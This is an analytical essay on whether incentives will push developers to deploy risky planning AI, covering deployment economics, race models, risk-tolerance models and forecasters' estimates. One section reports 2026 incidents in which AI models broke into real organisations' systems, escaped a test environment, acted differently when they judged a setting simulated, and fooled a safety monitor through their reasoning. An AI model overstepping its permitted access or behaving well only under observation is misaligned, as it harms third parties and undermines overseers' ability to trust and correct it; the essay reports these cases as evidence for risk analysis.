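Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that known risks will deter deployment. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Similarly, if nobody can give a cleaning robot the right objectives, he expects companies to have trouble selling cleaning robots, rather than lots of robots killing people's cats. Failures are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled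 orders. A bad enough failure could also kill the people who chose to deploy the system.

These incentives should keep systems that obviously misbehave off the market, because such systems aren't very useful. The incentives offer less protection against a system that behaves well in every test and seeks power only in circumstances its developer never tried. Carlsmith imagines that scientists create a species of chimpanzee much cleverer than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and business strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. Their work is excellent, but they don't care about helping people and would seize power given a good enough opportunity. Carlsmith thinks people would find it hard not to use the chimps once a pandemic started or a competitor began taking their advice.

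People want to use the chimps because they do good work, and that work also makes them look safe. A planning system could earn trust in the same way. If it had long-term goals, it might behave well in tests on purpose, because deployment would give it more influence. Developers might also deploy a system they believed was misaligned if they expected to profit before anything went wrong or thought they could contain the damage.

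### A simple rule for deployment

A short formula helps to show when usefulness changes the decision. Let B be what the developer expects to gain by deploying a system, p the probability that deployment causes a disaster, L the total loss in that disaster, and s the share of the loss that the developer bears. A developer that considers only its own expected gains and losses deploys if

B > s × p × L.

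Suppose B is $10 billion, which is realistic given the leading developers' revenue. Let p be 1%, L $5 trillion and s 2%. The expected loss to society is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. The developer bears only $1 billion of that, so it deploys and gains $9 billion on average. Society as a whole loses on average unless customers and others gain at least $40 billion on top of the developer's $10 billion. If B were only $0.5 billion, the developer wouldn't deploy.

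Usefulness affects the decision to deploy most near the $1 billion threshold. Raising B from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion leads the developer to deploy, but raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion has no effect because the developer would deploy anyway. When B is between $1 billion and $50 billion, the developer gains by deploying even though the expected harm to society is greater than the developer's profit.

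B also has to be the developer's gain over its next-best option. If a planning system would earn $10 billion and a simpler system with almost no risk would earn $9.7 billion, B is only $0.3 billion and the developer should choose the simpler one. Good alternatives could therefore prevent a dangerous deployment even if planning systems were extremely profitable.

A developer may bear only a small share of the losses from a disaster because companies can go bankrupt. A company worth $100 billion that lost everything would bear 2% of a $5 trillion loss. It would lose no more in a disaster ten times as bad, so its share would fall to 0.2%. The economist Joshua Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm often works better than restricting a technology in advance. But a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers have, so liability works less well for the largest disasters.

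Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emitters bear little of the harm they cause. But he notes that a large enough AI disaster could also quickly harm the decision-makers, and bankruptcy law can't protect them from that. Still, he doesn't think fear of death would stop everyone, because people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, military victory and even scientific discovery. Any single deployment might also add little to the danger, but if a hundred deployments each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

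Each developer acts on its own estimate of p, and some will get it wrong. With B at $0.5 billion, a developer deploys only if it thinks the risk is below 0.5%. Suppose the real risk is 1%, five developers could deploy the same system, and each has a 20% chance of putting the risk below 0.5%. The chance that at least one deploys is then about 67%. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize. Higher usefulness makes the problem worse. With B at $10 billion, a developer would hold back only if it thought the risk was above 10%.

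Developers can also delay a system to make it safer. Suppose six more months of testing would halve the risk in the original example, at a cost of $1 billion in lost sales. The delay would reduce society's expected loss by $25 billion, but the developer's by only $0.5 billion, so the developer would deploy at once. It would make the same choice even if its safety team knew exactly what to test.

### Races between developers

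Competition gives developers another reason not to delay, since a rival may take the lead in the meantime. Carlsmith describes a loop in which one developer cuts back on safety to stay ahead, its rivals do the same to keep up, and the first then has a reason to cut back further. But he points out that drug companies also race one another, and regulation, liability and customers' expectations have kept their safety standards from collapsing. Whether AI developers would behave differently depends on how much they would gain from winning and from cutting back on safety.

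Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

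Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth e times the safety level to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

safety level = μ / (e × n),

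or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams, each has less chance of winning anyway, so it loses less by taking risks, and the safety level falls to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. For μ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

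| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut safety. Less enmity makes the race safer. Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

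The model treats the value of success as fixed, so it has no separate measure of how useful the AI is. The race depends instead on enmity, which is how much a team loses when another team succeeds. A cure for cancer helps a team's members whoever finds it, so enmity should be low. An AI that gives its owner military superiority is also useful, but a rival's success with it would be much worse. Two systems could therefore be equally useful and produce very different races. The model also gives teams no option to stay out of the race, so it is a poor guide to whether one will start.

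Other models address the value of being ahead more directly. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes. But a valuable lead doesn't make every competitor reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

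Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information also turned out to depend on an assumption, that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two competing states, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and almost always when m is 100. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting safety.

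When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are close take more risks, and those that find they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, shared information is safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. States that don't even know their own capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

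Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned in 1961 that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose their cases to show different combinations of information and capability, so this one illustrates the model more than it tests it. The size of the buildup also doesn't show that the missiles were built carelessly.

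AI developers publish benchmark scores, so they know roughly how close they are to their rivals. On this model, whether knowing this makes them safer depends on how much a small lead is worth. Customers can switch between several companies' models, so a small lead is unlikely to win the whole market. But if AI speeds up AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, an early lead could grow and the race could become much more decisive.

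Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. The loser's safety seems likely to matter in AI, because a developer can cause harm during testing without releasing the leading product.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

Even a developer that bore the whole loss might deploy a system if the benefits were large enough. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He considers a planner who wants the best result for everyone and so takes everyone's losses into account.

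In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's annual consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth outweighs it. At a 2% risk, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and the planner shuts the AI down immediately. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures.

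If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the planner stops running it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That point eventually comes because people value life more relative to consumption as they get richer. How soon it comes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption is worth the same whether they start rich or poor. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

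Jones's second model has a one-time risk when people start using the AI. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
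| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they add years of life, which extinction would take away. The kind of benefit AI brings may therefore matter more than how much it adds to the economy.

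Carlsmith's last four probabilities multiply to about 10%, his 2021 estimate of the risk that APS systems permanently disempower humanity, given that they are feasible and the incentives to build and deploy them are strong. If permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction, a planner with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 would not accept that risk for 10% growth alone, but would accept it if people also lived longer.

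However, Jones compares using AI with not using it at all. If simpler systems could find most of the same cures, only the remaining cures should count as a benefit of the planning system, and the acceptable risk would be much lower. His calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. And it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would think extinction is worse because nobody survives to have descendants.

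Giving more weight to future generations doesn't always make the planner more cautious. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations are given more weight. But if AI also lengthens lives, future people benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples the planner would accept a risk above 90%.

Even when a risk is worth taking, it may be worth spending money to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In slides from the same year, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people. If so, a founder could sincerely believe that a gamble is good for humanity when most people would refuse it, and making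 the founder's company pay for all the harm wouldn't remove the disagreement.

### When a more productive technology should spread more slowly

The option of waiting is central to *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which models an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is a sign that the technology is safe, so society does best to start with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

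In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and leaves half of those sectors unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%.

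In this example, the best plan adopts the new technology more slowly if it improves faster. Reaching every sector takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so society loses proportionally less by starting a few years late.

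The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, so faster improvement there is a reason to adopt sooner. This probably applies to a cleaning robot that sometimes breaks a vase, but not to a system that could take control of a country's power grid.

Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, L in the deployment rule rises with usefulness. If B and L both double and the developer's share stays the same, the developer has no more reason to deploy than before. But if bankruptcy already limits what the developer can lose, its gain doubles while its expected loss stays the same. Greater usefulness then gives the developer more reason to deploy in the same cases where society should be more patient.

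Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion about firms, which adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. In their model, a separate tax for each sector could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they can at least ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

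A firm might slow down voluntarily if a disaster would cause it to lose more than its output. This is unlikely if firms bear only 2% of the damage. Even if the damage were five times a sector's output, the sector's firm would lose only a tenth of that output, and might keep using the technology after the disaster.

The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people become more confident the technology is safe as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted it, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely. Their model also assumes a planner who controls the whole economy, whereas a single company or country that waits has to consider what its rivals will do.

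### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

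In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. The instructions for each exercise had told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic had first thought the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

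The security tests are poor evidence that usefulness leads developers to deploy dangerous systems, because nobody had decided to let the models act on real organisations. Carlsmith calls such cases "unintentional deployment". The tests do show how easily a developer can underestimate p. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never tested the models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

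Better evidence comes from systems that Anthropic chose to use while acknowledging some risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic said its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work, although they had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. The company did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic also kept releasing models after the summer's disclosures, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

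So a known risk does not by itself stop deployment, at least when the developer thinks the risk is very small. This does not show that a developer would accept a large risk. Even Jones's most cautious planner would accept a risk of 1.9% in exchange for 10% growth. The incidents also did limited damage, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

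Anthropic also showed restraint by offering Mythos Preview only to certain customers, which meant giving up wider sales. After the incidents, it improved its monitoring, set stricter requirements for testing partners, and gave METR wide access to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this work as a response both to its own incidents and to one reported by the UK's AI Security Institute.

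Most of these measures probably cost little compared with what the models earn. Suspending internet access, for example, makes tests less realistic, but customers can keep using Claude. Under the deployment rule, we would expect this pattern, in which a developer accepts restrictions that cost little and still deploys valuable systems. Limiting Mythos Preview to certain customers cost more, but Anthropic still benefited from using the model in its own work. A developer that cared only about safety might also have chosen internal use, because a company can monitor use by its own staff more closely than use by its customers. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's conduct how much profit it would give up to avoid a serious risk.

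Carlsmith hoped that "warning shots", early cases of misaligned power-seeking in weaker systems, would lead people to take the problem seriously. His examples include escaping from a contained environment and gaining unauthorised access to resources. The incidents partly fit that description, but Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did, so the incidents are stronger evidence of recklessness than of a lasting interest in power.

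He also doubted that warnings would be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour they had seen without correcting its cause, and more capable systems might get better at noticing tests. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

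Carlsmith still worried that some developers would continue even after everyone had understood the warning. Anthropic says that safety and security must improve faster than capabilities, and that this is one reason it supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of AI development. It still releases models, perhaps because it wants a slower race but thinks it would gain little by slowing down alone, or because it thinks its present models are safe enough and is worried about later ones.

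Regulators could discourage risky deployments by making developers bear more of the cost. In the earlier example, raising the developer's share of the loss from 2% to 25% would raise its expected cost from $1 billion to $12.5 billion, and it would no longer deploy the $10 billion system. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

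Fines that companies pay only after a disaster would have much less effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion. If the chance of paying it is 1%, the fine adds only $15 million to the expected cost of deployment. The Commission's power to restrict a model's market access could matter far more, because it can reduce B before anything goes wrong.

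## How far the risk estimate moves when only the incentive premise changes

Someone who has weighed the evidence on agents and deployment may decide that 80% is the wrong probability for the incentive premise. The simplest way to see how much this matters is to change that number and keep the other five probabilities in Carlsmith's argument fixed, though a change in how useful planning systems are would probably affect some of the other premises too.

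### Changing one number

Multiplying Carlsmith's other five probabilities gives about 0.064, so

risk ≈ 0.064 × probability of the incentive premise.

The estimated risk is 1.3% if the incentive premise has a probability of 20%, 3.2% at 50%, 5.1% at 80% and 6.4% at 100%. Each ten-point increase in that probability raises the estimate by about 0.64 percentage points.

Because the incentive premise is already at 80%, the risk estimate has much more room to fall than to rise. Raising the premise to 100% would increase the estimate by only a quarter, while lowering it to 20% would reduce the estimate by three quarters. Someone who believes the 80% still shouldn't expect new evidence to lower the estimate on average. They think there is an 80% chance that the premise is true, which would add 1.3 percentage points, and a 20% chance that it is false, which would subtract 5.1. Weighted by their probabilities,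 these changes cancel out.

Greater confidence in the incentives can't fully explain why Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022. Even with the incentive premise at 100%, and with the two extra points he might allow for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, the 2021 figures give only about 8.4%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Changing the incentive premise alone could lower the estimate to 1%, but could not raise it anywhere near 40%.

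The formula is misleading at the bottom of the range. It gives zero risk if the incentive premise is certainly false, even though Carlsmith notes that people might build dangerous APS systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. Suppose catastrophes outside the six premises add 1.5 percentage points whatever the incentives are. Lowering the incentive premise from 80% to 20% then cuts the total risk from 6.6% to 2.8%, a fall of 58% instead of the 75% the formula gives. The true fall might be smaller still, since the less likely strong incentives are, the more of the risk would come from systems built without them.

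The 0.064 also includes a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Anyone who thinks the best agents of 2026 are already nearly APS systems has reason to use a higher probability. If feasibility were certain, the multiplier would be about 0.099, and the risk would be 2.0% with the incentive premise at 20%, 7.9% at 80% and 9.9% at 100%. A higher chance of feasibility therefore means that changing the incentive premise moves the risk by more percentage points, although the ratios between the estimates stay the same.

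In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter argument that leaves out the incentive premise. Its three premises are that APS systems will be feasible (65%), that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%), and that deployed misaligned systems will then disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. Doubts about incentives still affect this estimate, because he lowers the second figure from the original 40% on the grounds that fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy without strong incentives.

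### From usefulness to incentives

Someone who doubts that planning systems are especially useful shouldn't lower their probability for the incentive premise by the same amount, because Carlsmith's arguments from the cost of available techniques and from by-products would still apply.

Let u be the probability that comparative usefulness alone is enough to make the premise true, t the probability that the available techniques are enough, and b the probability that by-products are enough. If the three are independent, the premise is false only when all of them fail, so its probability is

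1 − (1 − u)(1 − t)(1 − b).

Carlsmith gives no separate figures for the three reasons, so the values in the table are only illustrative. The first pair, t = 20% and b = 15%, reproduces his 80% when u is about 70%. The second pair, t = 50% and b = 30%, gives the other reasons more weight.

| Usefulness is enough (u) | Premise, with t = 20% and b = 15% | Risk | Premise, with t = 50% and b = 30% | Risk |
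|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 2.1% | 65% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 46% | 2.9% | 72% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 80% | 5.1% | 90% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 93% | 6.0% | 97% | 6.2% |

With the first pair, lowering the probability that planning is useful from 70% to 20% reduces the risk estimate from 5.1% to 2.9%. With the second pair, the same change reduces it only from 5.7% to 4.6%. So two people can agree about how useful planning is but disagree about how much that affects the risk, because one of them expects developers to end up with planning systems anyway.

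Developers have preferred general models since 2021, which supports a higher t. But t is the probability that cost leads developers to choose APS systems specifically, and a general model may not be an APS system.

The formula also has two faults with opposite effects. It overstates the premise's probability by keeping b fixed when u falls, although by-products are less likely where planning helps little. If b were only 5% in the case where usefulness has no chance of being enough, the first pair would give a premise of 24% and a risk of 1.5%, instead of 32% and 2.1%. The formula understates the probability by leaving out reasons that are sufficient only in combination. For example, a company might buy a planning system that is slightly better and slightly cheaper than the alternatives, when neither advantage alone would have persuaded it.

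u is a probability, not a measure of how useful agents are. It can't exceed 100%, so it wouldn't rise tenfold if agents became ten times as valuable. Once planning systems are clearly worth choosing over the alternatives for some important work, improving them further has almost no effect on the incentive premise. This is one reason very different forecasts of AI's economic value can lead to almost the same estimate here.

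### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities. Eleven of the twelve reviewers whose figures are public gave a probability for the incentive premise. The twelfth, Nate Soares, did not, but he put the overall risk above 77%. The table compares each reviewer's probability for the incentive premise with the product of their other five probabilities. Two reviewers left a premise unanswered, so they have no product.

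| Reviewer | Incentive premise | Other five multiplied | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 48% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 80% | – | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 80% | 0.65% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 80% | 0.51% | 0.4% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 18% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 50% | 18% | 9% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 4.5% | 2% |
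| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | – | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |

Some of the overall estimates differ from the product of the separate answers. For example, Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%.

Garfinkel's row is the most surprising, because he supplied many of the reasons for doubting that valuable work needs planning, and his review asked for more clarity about planning and modular systems. Yet he kept the incentive premise at 80% and still reached an overall risk of 0.4%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's. He gave a 30% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and only 15% to the premise that aligned ones would be much harder to build. Raising his incentive premise from 80% to 100% would add a tenth of a percentage point to his overall estimate. The same change with Kokotajlo's other answers would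 add almost ten points.

Little of the disagreement between these two reviewers comes from the incentive premise. Kokotajlo's product of the six probabilities is about 107 times Garfinkel's, but his probability for incentives is only 1.1 times as high. His probability is 2.6 times as high for feasibility, 5 times for alignment difficulty, 1.8 times for high-impact failures, 3.2 times for disempowerment and 1.3 times for catastrophe. Multiplying the six ratios gives the factor of 107.

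Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which allows the same comparison for all the reviewers at once. Each premise's share of the disagreement is then the covariance between its logarithm and the logarithm of the total, divided by the variance of the logarithm of the total. The shares add up to 100%. Nine reviewers answered all six questions. Thorstad's total is so low that it dominates the result, so the table also gives the shares without him.

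| Premise | Share among all nine | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives are strong | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment is much harder | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures occur | 6% | 17% |
| Humanity loses power permanently | 36% | 25% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0% | 11% |

In both calculations, the incentive premise explains less than a tenth of the disagreement, while the difficulty of alignment and the chance of permanent disempowerment together explain at least half. The order of the smaller shares means little because one person's estimates can change it.

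The 2% has two causes. First, without Thorstad, the reviewers' answers on incentives range only from 50% to 90%, which is proportionally narrower than the range for any other premise. Second, the reviewers who gave lower answers on incentives weren't the ones with the lowest overall risk estimates. Nanda gave incentives 50% and still reached 9%, while Aschenbrenner gave 80% and reached 0.5%.

Thorstad is the one reviewer who strongly doubted the premise, giving it 20%, though his later published criticism of the argument focuses on other steps. If he were certain of the incentives, his total would still be only about one in a million, because he gave a 0.1% chance that alignment would be much harder and a 0.5% chance that the failures would grow into permanent disempowerment.

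These shares measure disagreement among a few reviewers, not the importance of each premise. If all the reviewers had put the incentive premise at 80% and been wrong, its share would be zero, but every estimate would still need a large correction. The reviewers also answered in the early 2020s, before companies sold agents for long tasks, and some might give the premise a higher probability now.

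A group of superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, produced a similar pattern when the forecasting company Good Judgment combined their views on Carlsmith's six premises in 2023. They put the incentive premise at 90%, ten points above Carlsmith, and were also higher on feasibility (80%) and alignment difficulty (58%). But they gave only 25% to high-impact failures, 5% to permanent disempowerment and 40% to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly about the whole argument. The two results can differ without either being a mistake, because each figure is a median, and the product of several medians usually differs from the median of the products.

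If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, the product of their estimates would have fallen from 0.21% to 0.19%. Their optimism came almost entirely from what they expected to happen after the systems were built.

Even a much larger disagreement about incentives wouldn't fully explain the widest gaps between forecasters. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of about 167. If one group were certain of the incentive premise and the other gave it a 20% chance, that would account for a factor of 5, and the groups would still have to differ by a factor of about 33 on everything else.

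### Ranges instead of single numbers

People who give the premise a probability of 80% might accept anything from 60% to 95%, and they are at least as unsure about the other premises. Two models replace Carlsmith's single numbers with ranges to show how this uncertainty affects the overall risk estimate.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but left out the one about whether the technology would be feasible and added one about whether people would deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. Respondents gave strong incentives an average probability of 97.2%. Multiplying the averages for all six questions gave an 18.7% risk from out-of-control AI.

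Froolow then used a computer to pick a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions separately and multiply the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times to get a distribution of risks. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were at or above 50%. He summarized the results with a geometric mean, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. It was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original figure.

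The low results are common because one low answer makes the product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. If five probabilities are 60% and the sixth is 10%, the product is below 1%. Raising one of the 60% answers to 100% increases the product to only about 1.3%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is lower than people thought, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and we think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible combinations are equally likely, and their risks are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but in 400 such situations, 100 of each kind, we would expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 25%, which is the mean of the four risks. Multiplying the two average probabilities, 50% and 50%, gives the same result.

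The mean is the right figure for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. In Froolow's simulation, the ordinary mean was about 9.6%, six times his headline result. That is still below 18.7%, partly because he averaged the survey answers in a way that gives extreme probabilities more weight.

Mixing different people's answers also lowered the mean, because a respondent who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about others, and random mixing removes that correlation. When Froolow instead multiplied each person's own answers, the mean was about 17.3% and the geometric mean about 2.3%. He acknowledges that his method works badly if the premises are strongly correlated.

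The distribution is still useful for deciding what to study. Froolow compared the simulations in which the risk was below 3% with those in which it was above 35%. The answers about incentives looked almost the same in both groups, so learning more about incentives would do little to show whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. Answers about whether an AI could go on to disempower humanity differed much more.

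However, this result was almost inevitable, since nearly everyone in the survey thought strong incentives were almost certain. Froolow also asked about AGI rather than APS systems, and a respondent could be sure that companies will want AGI but quite unsure whether it will plan with an understanding of power. His findings are good evidence that people who worry about AI risk mostly agree on this premise, but they don't address the view that simpler systems will do the work.

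The second model comes from the 2023 workshop whose participants found "advanced capabilities" too vague. Martin, Chrisman and Englander built it in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises, or choose those of Carlsmith or his reviewers, and see how the total risk estimate changes. They can also replace each probability with a distribution as wide as the range of the reviewers' estimates.

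The model converts each reviewer's probability p into its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to the results, which keeps every simulated probability between 0 and 100%. For the eleven answers on incentives, with the curve centred on 80%, about two thirds of the distribution lies between 57% and 92%. The mean is about 76%, because probabilities can fall further below 80% than they can rise above it. With Carlsmith's other five numbers fixed, the risk falls only from 5.1% to 4.9%. Uncertainty about incentives alone therefore has little effect on the risk estimate, provided the average stays close to 80%.

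With wide distributions for all six premises, the median moves much further. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, it falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the uncertainty grows, while the mean stays almost constant. Martin and colleagues explain this with the identity

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov is the covariance. If two uncertain probabilities are independent, their covariance is zero, and the average of their product is the product of their averages however wide the distributions are. The mean in the model does drop slightly, but only because widening the curves holds each premise's median fixed and lets its average slip, as in the fall from 80% to 76%.

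The effect on the median reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things to happen. Suppose people avoid a catastrophe only if two things both go right, and each again has a probability of either 10% or 90%. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median risk is 91%, although the mean risk is 75%. Soares and some others think survival does require many things to go right. Extra uncertainty would raise their median risk estimate and lower Carlsmith's, which is a good reason not to treat either shift as evidence about AI.

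Froolow took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations. They wanted to know the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilisation. Uncertainty changes the answer there, because that probability depends on how much of the distribution for the number of civilisations lies near zero, and there can be a good chance of none even when the average is high. Carlsmith estimates the probability of a single event, which depends only on the mean.

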